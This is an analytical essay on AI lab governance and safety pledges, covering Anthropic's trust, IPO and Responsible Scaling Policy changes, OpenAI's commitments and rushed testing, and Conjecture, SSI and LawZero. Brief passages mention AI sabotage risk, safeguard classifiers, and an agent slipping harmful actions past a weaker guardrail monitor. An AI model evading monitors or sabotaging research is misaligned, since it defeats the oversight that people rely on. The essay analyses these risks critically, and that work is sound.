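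Under such a rule, employees could protect the trustees from the founders. Many joined because they believed in Anthropic's mission, and some have criticised the company publicly. But they depend on the founders for their jobs, and a trust that stopped a profitable model could lower the value of their shares. Whatever their voting rights, they could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

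### Shareholders and founders

Anthropic's structure gives it strong formal protection from shareholders. They can't elect a majority of the board, win a general vote if the founders unite against them, or accept a takeover bid on their own. The directors may also legally choose a less profitable course.

But a company still needs money whatever its voting rules, and investors can pay less for its shares if they expect it to hold back its models. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), which sells data to investors, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 but thought the details could move it anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. The unknown details included whether the founders would get control and whether the trust would keep its status. Investors therefore had reason to think both could affect the share price.

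Protection against the founders is much weaker. The trustees can't order a pause themselves. If they thought a new model too dangerous and Amodei wanted to release it, they would have to persuade their directors, or replace them with people who would overrule or dismiss him. Each step is possible, but the model could be released before they finished. At OpenAI, the foundation's safety committee can halt a release directly, although its members have their own reasons to hesitate.

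It is also not obvious that Anthropic's board would be the one to make such a decision. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement to leave it to the board. But Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the filing does show who can pause a release, and advises investors to test whether that authority would hold after a missed revenue target. Both could be right if a manager can pause a model but doesn't have to ask the directors before releasing it.

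Anthropic also uses the trust's power to give a founder more influence over the board. Because the trust controls most of the seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on its nominating committee, according to KSL.

Founder control has a reasonable defence. The founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, so they have less to gain personally from a higher share price than most chief executives. They also know the technology better than most fund managers. If investors are the main threat to Anthropic's mission, then people who care about safety should want the founders to have voting control.

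But investors may not be the main threat, since OpenAI's founders wanted to lead the field even when they relied on donations. Anthropic's founders could also move too fast while sincerely believing their argument for building frontier models. Shielding them from shareholders would not correct that mistake, and it may even remove a source of caution, since shareholders who feared a ruinous accident could not make the founders slow down.

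NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Amodei saying at the stock market listing that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, is less willing to rely on character and argues that the company's mission "needs machinery". Anthropic has built a good deal of it, but the parts meant to restrain the founders depend heavily on what the trustees are willing to do.

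### The trustees and their record

Frazier called choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the mission but also raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

Only one of those first five, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still a trustee when Anthropic filed. He is the chair and runs a global health charity. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. The other two are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. One seat was empty. Christiano, the best-known alignment researcher among the original trustees, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September.

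All four have experience that could help a powerful company behave responsibly, but none made his career in AI alignment. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Without a specialist among them, the trustees may find it hard to challenge Anthropic's researchers on technical evidence about whether a model is safe, unless they use their right to the company's resources to get independent advice.

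The trustees' best-documented acts are their choices of directors. Before the share sale, the directors they had chosen were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell form the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan's experience is useful because drug companies have to prove their products safe before selling them, though AI developers don't yet have tests as reliable as drug trials.

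It is hard to tell from outside whether the trustees have ever changed a decision about a model. Anthropic says they select directors and advise the board and the company's leaders, and they also have a role in approving its risk reports. If they privately talked Amodei out of a release, the public might never hear of it, and the trustees would look the same as if they had accepted everything he proposed.

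Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly". For the trust, the clearest test would be a profitable model that the founders wanted to release and the trustees did not. Before then, the trustees could make their influence easier to judge by publishing each year which decisions they questioned and how the board responded.

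## Written promises to slow down or stop

Anthropic's charter and trust determine who makes decisions but leave the choice to them, so its directors could lawfully release a dangerous model or hold it back. A written pledge can be more specific by naming a trigger, such as a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and an action the lab will take, such as stopping training until it has better safeguards. If the lab carries on regardless, its staff, customers and critics can use the text to show that it broke its word.

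A lab will probably keep such a promise as long as breaking it would hurt its reputation more than keeping it would hurt its business. The potential harm to its business tends to grow over time. Anthropic made its best-known pledge in 2023, when it had far less business to lose by falling behind for a few months than it has now. A lab that can rewrite its own pledge never has to break it, because it can publish a new version, with reasons for the change, before the conditions for slowing down or stopping are met.

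### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It said it would work out the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

OpenAI still publishes the promise and has never acted on it. The promise applies only if OpenAI itself judges that a rival shares its values and takes safety seriously, that the rival will probably succeed within about two years, and that OpenAI is behind. Anthropic in 2026 is the obvious candidate. Dario Amodei had been saying since 2024 that very powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and his company led its American rivals for part of the year. But Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and a company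 that believes this will rarely conclude that a rival will build it first.

### A fifth of the compute

OpenAI made its next well-known pledge in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over the four years.

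Fortune reported in May 2024 that it was unclear whether OpenAI's promise meant the team should get 20% of the compute every year, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of the 20% at the end. The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI spread the 20% evenly over four years and its total supply doubled every year, the team's share would fall from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

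Fortune's anonymous sources said the team never got close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike, who resigned that month along with Sutskever, said something similar in public. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team, ten months into its four-year plan, and moved its work to other research groups.

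Outsiders couldn't have noticed the shortfall, because OpenAI published neither its total compute nor the team's share. They depended on insiders to tell them, but Vox reported the same month that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

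Anthropic went further in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), groups of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic promised to pause a model's development or release if the model was about to reach a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. In the March 2025 version, Anthropic (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate protection.

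To meet the third level of its pledge, ASL-3, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are AI systems that check users' requests and a model's answers and block help with chemical or biological weapons. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that it has introduced safeguards as a precaution when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the policy made safeguards a condition of launching new models. It also reports that the cost of ASL-3 was reasonable.

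Anthropic changed its promise over time. In October 2024 it admitted several small lapses, including finishing a round of tests three days late, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff wouldn't rush them. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 security standard, it stopped requiring that standard to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This is plausible, but making the change so close to the launch makes the argument less convincing.

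Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception based on what rivals did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how Anthropic widened it. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. This condition is much easier to meet than the first because an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards is enough.

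### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The company still promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did. But it turned tougher measures, such as security that could stop a government from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry, and it dropped the implied promise to pause.

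Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem behind the race. It argued that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It also thought some of the measures might be impossible for one company. The research institute RAND had judged that its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

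Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, describe another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. This incentive matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was for biological weapons. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

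The same difficulty was arising with AI research. Under version 2.2, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it wasn't hiding the problem. The timing fits the company's account of a bad incentive, but it also fits the suspicion that the company gave in to that incentive.

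Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of what it would do to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued two additions, the Risk Report and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Risk Report, published every three to six months, explains why Anthropic chose to proceed and also covers some models it uses only internally. The Roadmap sets dated but non-binding goals.

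They were also seriously worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A real pause would have done much more to convince governments that the danger was serious than a report that calls the risk unacceptable while the release goes ahead. They thought Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals.

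Mowshowitz objects that many people relied on the old promises to make important decisions. Someone who joined Anthropic because it had promised to stop can't take back the years spent there. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the pause was binding.

The collective action problem already existed in 2023, when Anthropic had competitors and could have seen that pausing alone might leave it behind. Anthropic says it had expected governments to recognise the danger and act by the time models became this capable, and that they didn't. That explains the original promise, but it means the promise depended on a political forecast that most readers didn't know about. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen".

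### The promise now in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the company still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. An appendix sets out three promises about how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning ones that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
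|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model and leads | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its safeguards match or exceed theirs |
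| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

The table omits the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to. Its promise for when it is ahead may rarely apply, because Amodei says American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If four months counts as "soon" for a rival to have a comparable model, Anthropic doesn't have to wait.

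Before 2026, Anthropic had to keep to a high standard unless it could show that a rival was falling short of it. It now has to keep only to a lower standard unless it can show that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, so the change means that the policy now favours carrying on rather than stopping when Anthropic is in doubt.

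Anthropic can also change the policy quickly. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust must approve some risk reports but has no veto over the policy. The company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, and three of them changed the threshold for automated AI research.

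### A threshold met in November 2026

Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has helped to double the rate of progress. Doubling is a demanding standard because progress multiplies from year to year. In Anthropic's example, if developers would normally make training nine times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would mean fitting two years' progress into one and making training 81 times more effective.

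METR examined Anthropic's private evidence for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from Anthropic's own figures, just under the 2 times that the policy requires. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is well within the uncertainty of such estimates, so the decision about whether the models have crossed it rests on the company's judgment.

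Readers can't easily check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but it means that competition between labs makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a lab is keeping its promises to slow down or stop.

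On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement. The policy does not require a pause when the threshold is met. Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep records of all its critical AI development, test its models' alignment more closely, and write regular reports that an outside expert will review.

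The declaration gives some support to Anthropic's argument about incentives, since it came after the company had removed the pause that might have followed. Anthropic gave up that pause to make such honesty easier, so a warning that AI may soon be improving itself at double speed now leads to more monitoring and paperwork, while the work can continue.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 barred it from releasing a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, and from further developing one whose risk remained "critical". In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of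 severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

OpenAI's clause is tighter than Anthropic's October 2024 exception in one way, because outsiders can see whether a rival has released a model but usually can't see whether it is about to pass a threshold. OpenAI also has to tell the public that it is lowering its standards. The condition about overall risk is weaker, because any company can believe that it adds little to an already dangerous situation. A developer's safeguards can also be stronger than a careless rival's and still be inadequate.

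### Tests that had to fit a launch date

A promise to test a model before release means little if the release date takes priority over the tests. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into one week and had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful but that it hadn't cut corners.

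In September 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days to finish testing in nine days and had no time to double-check their results. According to its sources, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's published assessment in August had rated persuasion as a medium risk, which the framework allowed. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework.

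Testing times seem to have shortened more generally. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for work that had previously taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said it took two months to discover some of its dangerous abilities. Some testers of o3, a later model, expected to have less than a week. OpenAI answered that it had automated many of its tests and become more efficient. Automation could explain much of the change, especially for a model that differs only slightly from the previous one, but it can't explain why a test should finish the day before a rival's conference.

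### A delay that no pledge required

Anthropic has slowed down without having promised to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

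Amodei added a pledge that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calculated that if six more generations of models separated us from disaster, these pauses would gain 84 days in total. He also noted that Amodei wants the law to impose a pause of 60 to 90 days on everyone but won't adopt one that long alone. The pledge has a clear length and a fairly clear trigger, but Anthropic calls it an experiment, so the company can end it without breaking its word.

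Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85, after falling below their offer price of $83 the week before. This suggests that a lab can announce a short delay without scaring off its funders, though one morning's trading in a volatile new stock is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else.

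Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he didn't say what evidence would persuade him. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that it isn't always obvious when the company had a choice.

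### Why some promises held

A pledge's age is a poor guide to its strength. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival is the oldest of these pledges, and it has survived because it has never required OpenAI to give anything up. The companies did better with specific tasks that they could finish without falling behind. Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards it had promised. It also aimed, by 1 January 2027, to be at least as good as all its outside testers combined at finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal wasn't binding, but unlike the 20% pledge, it had a clear test of success.

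No frontier company has yet kept a promise to stop when stopping would have meant losing the lead, since Anthropic withdrew its promise before it faced that choice. Clearer thresholds would not have prevented the withdrawal. A lab could make such a promise harder to withdraw by letting trustees with no financial stake veto any weakening of it, or by publishing each change a year before it takes effect. A year is longer than the usual gap between frontier models, so the lab would have to decide whether to keep its promise before it knew which model the promise would hold back.

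## Labs that try to do without products or investors

A lab without customers or shareholders could more easily keep a promise to pause. Conjecture, Safe Superintelligence and LawZero have each moved partway towards that position. Conjecture took venture capital but intended to make money from products that didn't need a frontier model. Safe Superintelligence also has investors, but plans to sell nothing until it reaches its goal. LawZero is a nonprofit that relies on donors and, since September 2026, on two governments.

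### Conjecture's modest products

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London to do alignment research on a larger scale. Most of the early team came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built language models and gave them away. In its April launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) named Patrick and John Collison, who founded Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, among its investors.

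Conjecture's founders argued that a for-profit company could raise money quickly, and that if it appealed to many investors, it could choose those who supported its mission. They also kept complete control of the company. In the LessWrong forum version of *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, they said they hadn't settled on a product but might sell tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, or access to useful models. "We don't intend to push the capabilities frontier," they wrote, and they didn't think they would have to do so to make a profit. Their first product was a transcription program called Verbalize.

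In June 2023, anonymous critics published a long attack on Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with AI safety workers and donors. They put its funding at $10 million and thought that many of its investors had little interest in alignment. They also argued that Leahy had already contributed to the AI race through his involvement in EleutherAI and in Stability AI, a start-up known for its image generator.

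Their best argument was that if a Conjecture product sold well, a competitor could copy it and run the copy on a stronger model. Conjecture would then have to train its own frontier model or pay a frontier company to use one. The product's success would also show other investors that language models could make money, which would bring more capital into the industry.

The critics also reported that an experienced safety researcher recalled Leahy saying he would tell investors he was very interested in making products, even though the company's main concern was safety. If that is accurate, Leahy was promising investors more commercial ambition than he had. Someone who cares about safety might forgive this, but investors who believe in a product plan expect a product, and a founder who wants to raise a second round has to show them one.

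Conjecture had already accepted some of the complaints about the quality of its early research. Since 2022 it had said publicly that its founders were in control, so investors couldn't order them to build anything. But founder control doesn't address the worry about the next funding round, when new investors can decline to invest. Defenders of the company asked whether the critics had spoken to its investors, and how they could know what Leahy had told those investors in private. Another forum user wanted the critics to disclose their own funding and affiliations. These are fair objections to the charge about Leahy, which rests on one unnamed person's memory, but they don't address the argument about successful products.

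By then Conjecture had turned to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems that reason in steps a person can follow, and many of its interpretability researchers had left. In December 2024 it published a roadmap for software built on this idea. By late 2026 it had not become a frontier company or broken its promise not to push the frontier, though it could hardly have done either with so little funding.

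### What Safe Superintelligence sold to investors

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) claims on its website that its business model keeps its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It has no quarterly sales figures to justify and no customers to lose to a rival with a better model. On the same page, SSI says it plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but it doesn't explain how it would measure that.

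Investors have paid a great deal for this plan:

| Date | New money | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Spring 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | Reportedly $5 billion, from NVIDIA | Not disclosed |

SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold between its first two funding rounds, while the company showed the public nothing. It may also have raised money without announcing it. According to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), the data company PitchBook counted $7 billion raised before the NVIDIA deal, $4 billion more than the total of the two known rounds.

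NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, invested after what NVIDIA (2026) called "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. Its announcement mentions alignment once, where it describes the research as a route to "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence". It introduces Sutskever through his work on AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the current boom, and on AlphaGo, the GPT models and o1, all of which were advances in capabilities. Investors before NVIDIA may also have seen private evidence about safety, but the public case for buying SSI's shares has been that Sutskever has made AI much more powerful several times and may do it again.

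Investors in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) still seem to be funding it for the capabilities it promises, though they expect them later. Those who bought in at a valuation of $32 billion need the company to become worth far more, and a safe system of modest ability wouldn't achieve that. The arrangement does have the benefit of removing the monthly comparison with rivals, so researchers can spend a year on work that produces no benchmark score. But the pressure returns whenever SSI needs more compute than it can pay for.

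In 2026, SSI began moving towards the expensive kind of work that led OpenAI to turn to Microsoft for funding in 2019. In November 2025, Sutskever had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, and that SSI was a research company. Eight months later, Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported SSI's announcement that "our research is worth scaling" and that it would have ten times as much compute within a year. The two statements are consistent, since a lab may reasonably do small experiments first and larger ones once those work.

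Sutskever has also become less definite about releasing nothing before superintelligence. In the same interview he defended the original plan as a way to stay out of the "rat race", but said it might change because superintelligence might take a long time to build and people might need to see powerful AI at work to understand it. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting site, notes his remark that even a "straight shot" could involve gradual deployment. OpenAI makes much the same argument for releasing its models in steps. SSI has loosened its plan but not yet replaced it, and still advertises "one goal and one product".

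In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, but named no investor who said so. It also reported a prediction by Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, that the company would launch its first model within days, but no launch followed. As of 14 November, FutureSearch had found no model, product, paper or public demonstration from the company in its 29 months. If investors were pressing for a product, SSI had so far resisted them, to its credit.

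SSI has had less success in keeping its leaders. Daniel Gross, a co-founder who was chief executive at the time, left in 2025 for Meta's new superintelligence group, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). SSI had reportedly just refused Meta's offer to buy the whole company.

### LawZero's AI that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. It had $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Press reports at the time put the sum at nearly US$30 million, so the larger figure is probably in Canadian dollars. The donors, who get no share of any profits, included the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

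LawZero wants to build an AI system that isn't an agent, meaning it doesn't choose actions to reach a goal. Bengio and several colleagues described the design, called Scientist AI, in a paper four months before LawZero's launch. One part of the system would produce theories to explain the data it has seen. Another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities that reflect how unsure it is.

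Such a system could act as a guardrail on other AI systems. Suppose an AI agent at a bank proposes to change some security settings. The guardrail estimates the chance that the change will cause serious harm, say 1 in 500, and blocks it if that is above a limit people have set, say 1 in 10,000. Because the guardrail only predicts, Bengio hopes it will have no goals of its own to hide.

A user could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be most likely to achieve some aim and carrying out the answer. So LawZero can't escape the worry about capabilities just by declining to build an agent itself.

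In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will go towards a Berlin office and a partnership on Canadian sovereign compute, which is computing power under national control. The governments won't ask for a return on shares, but they get a local office and a stronger national computing industry. They may also lose interest after an election. Because they are paying for what LawZero describes as a fundamentally new form of advanced AI, they too may come to want something impressive.

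C$300 million is roughly US$215 million, at about 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the compute to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $78 million. LawZero's original donations wouldn't have covered that. The government money would cover it more than twice, but would cover little of the cost of a 2026 frontier model. In the first half of that year, Anthropic spent the same amount on compute for research and development about every four days.

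### Secrecy as a separate tool

Any lab can withhold its research, whoever pays for it. Researchers trying to understand a model may discover how to make it stronger, so Conjecture withheld its work by default and reviewed anything it wanted to share. Under the internal rules it published in July 2022, staff classed each project as secret (known only to named individuals), private (open to a defined group) or public. *Orthogonal*, the founding post of another alignment group, cites the policy as "a sensible precedent".

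The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that SSI discouraged staff from naming the company on LinkedIn. That may explain why 智东西 found only 33 employees listed there in July 2026, while Globes put the staff at more than 50 a month later.

This probably slows the spread of methods, but some information still gets out. When SSI announced that its research was worth scaling, competitors learned that Sutskever thought something had worked. Globes then reported speculation that SSI's model could keep updating its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as it reads. Even if the speculation is wrong, it gives rivals an idea to try.

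Outsiders lose more from secrecy, because they can't tell whether a secret lab has solved a hard safety problem or made no progress. Other labs also can't use its solution or find the mistake in it. Conjecture's critics complained that they had too little information to judge cognitive emulation. The public can't check whether safety is ahead of capabilities at SSI, or whether anyone there has found a way to tell. Secrecy can also make it harder for rivals to hold back together, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

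Investors who can't inspect results have to rely on reputation, which gives famous founders an advantage. Few researchers have a reputation like Sutskever's. Investors with enough money to insist on seeing the research may have other interests. NVIDIA saw SSI's research, and it also sells chips to SSI's competitors. In September 2025, it announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI (NVIDIA, 2025). Alphabet, Google's parent company, is also an investor in SSI.

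NVIDIA's visit shows that SSI can give an outsider access without publishing anything. SSI could give the same access to an evaluator with no stake in the company, who could publish a verdict on safety while keeping the methods confidential. Anthropic has a similar arrangement with METR, although the redactions show how much a lab may still want to hide.

### Independence and scale

Sutskever told Patel that the gap in computing power was smaller than it looked, because larger companies spend much of their money on serving customers and developing products. He has a point, but even excluding the cost of serving customers, Anthropic spent so much on research in early 2026 that NVIDIA's reported $5 billion would last about three months at that rate. SSI is betting that a better idea will make up for having less computing power. If it doesn't, the company will have to raise much more, and investors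 will want to know what the first few billion dollars produced.

Conjecture and LawZero need less money because they didn't set out to build the strongest model. LawZero may not be able to stay small, though. Bengio told The Guardian at the launch that a guardrail has to be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. An agent that understands a situation better than its guardrail could propose a harmful action that looks harmless to the guardrail. He therefore hoped to prove the method on openly available models first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the frontier models.

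Governments could pay to train the guardrail if they funded it like a space programme, and LawZero could then remain a nonprofit, but C$300 million falls far short. Alternatively, a frontier company, which already has the chips, could train the guardrail itself. LawZero would keep its independence, but the company would set the limit above which the guardrail blocks an action, and would decide whether to raise that limit if the guardrail kept blocking a profitable product.

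## Evaluators and research groups that live on grants

Most safety nonprofits need far less money than LawZero. An evaluator such as METR can operate with a few dozen researchers and permission to use other developers' models. It has no shares to sell or customers to satisfy, but it has to persuade a small number of donors to renew their grants, and it depends on the labs it evaluates to let it see anything important.

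### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

Donors who care about safety can still end up paying for capabilities. When OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for money for safety research, the funder proposed a larger commitment. In March 2017 it recommended $10 million a year for three years in general support. Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with another director, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what the money would buy.

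The funder reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. So it funded OpenAI largely because OpenAI was good at advancing capabilities. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the grant as larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI mainly gained approval, because a donor known for worrying about AI was now treating OpenAI as a safety project.

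Open Philanthropy and OpenAI also had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this on the grant's web page, where it also said it had relied heavily on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI one of the two organisations that best fitted its plans. Disclosure lets readers allow for such ties, but Open Philanthropy still took advice about OpenAI from people who worked there.

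The effect of the board seat is hard to judge. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research and for studying future policy problems. He was a director when OpenAI created its capped-profit company and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, so his presence didn't stop the lab from taking investors' money. Defenders of the grant think OpenAI would have turned to investors even sooner without it. Critics reply that an extra $30 million paid for more experiments, which raised the chance of a result that would impress Microsoft. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has published board records that would show which was larger.

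Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and in 2023 voted to dismiss Altman, who returned within five days. If the grant helped bring her onto the board, that may have been its largest effect on OpenAI's governance.

### Depending on one donor

Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the size of its grant because OpenAI had other donors. In a footnote, it warned that an organisation that gets most of its money from one funder may become accountable mainly to that funder. The funder must then either give guidance that nobody else balances, which may distort the work, or leave the organisation with almost no accountability. Open Philanthropy added that its other grantees in AI were closer to this position.

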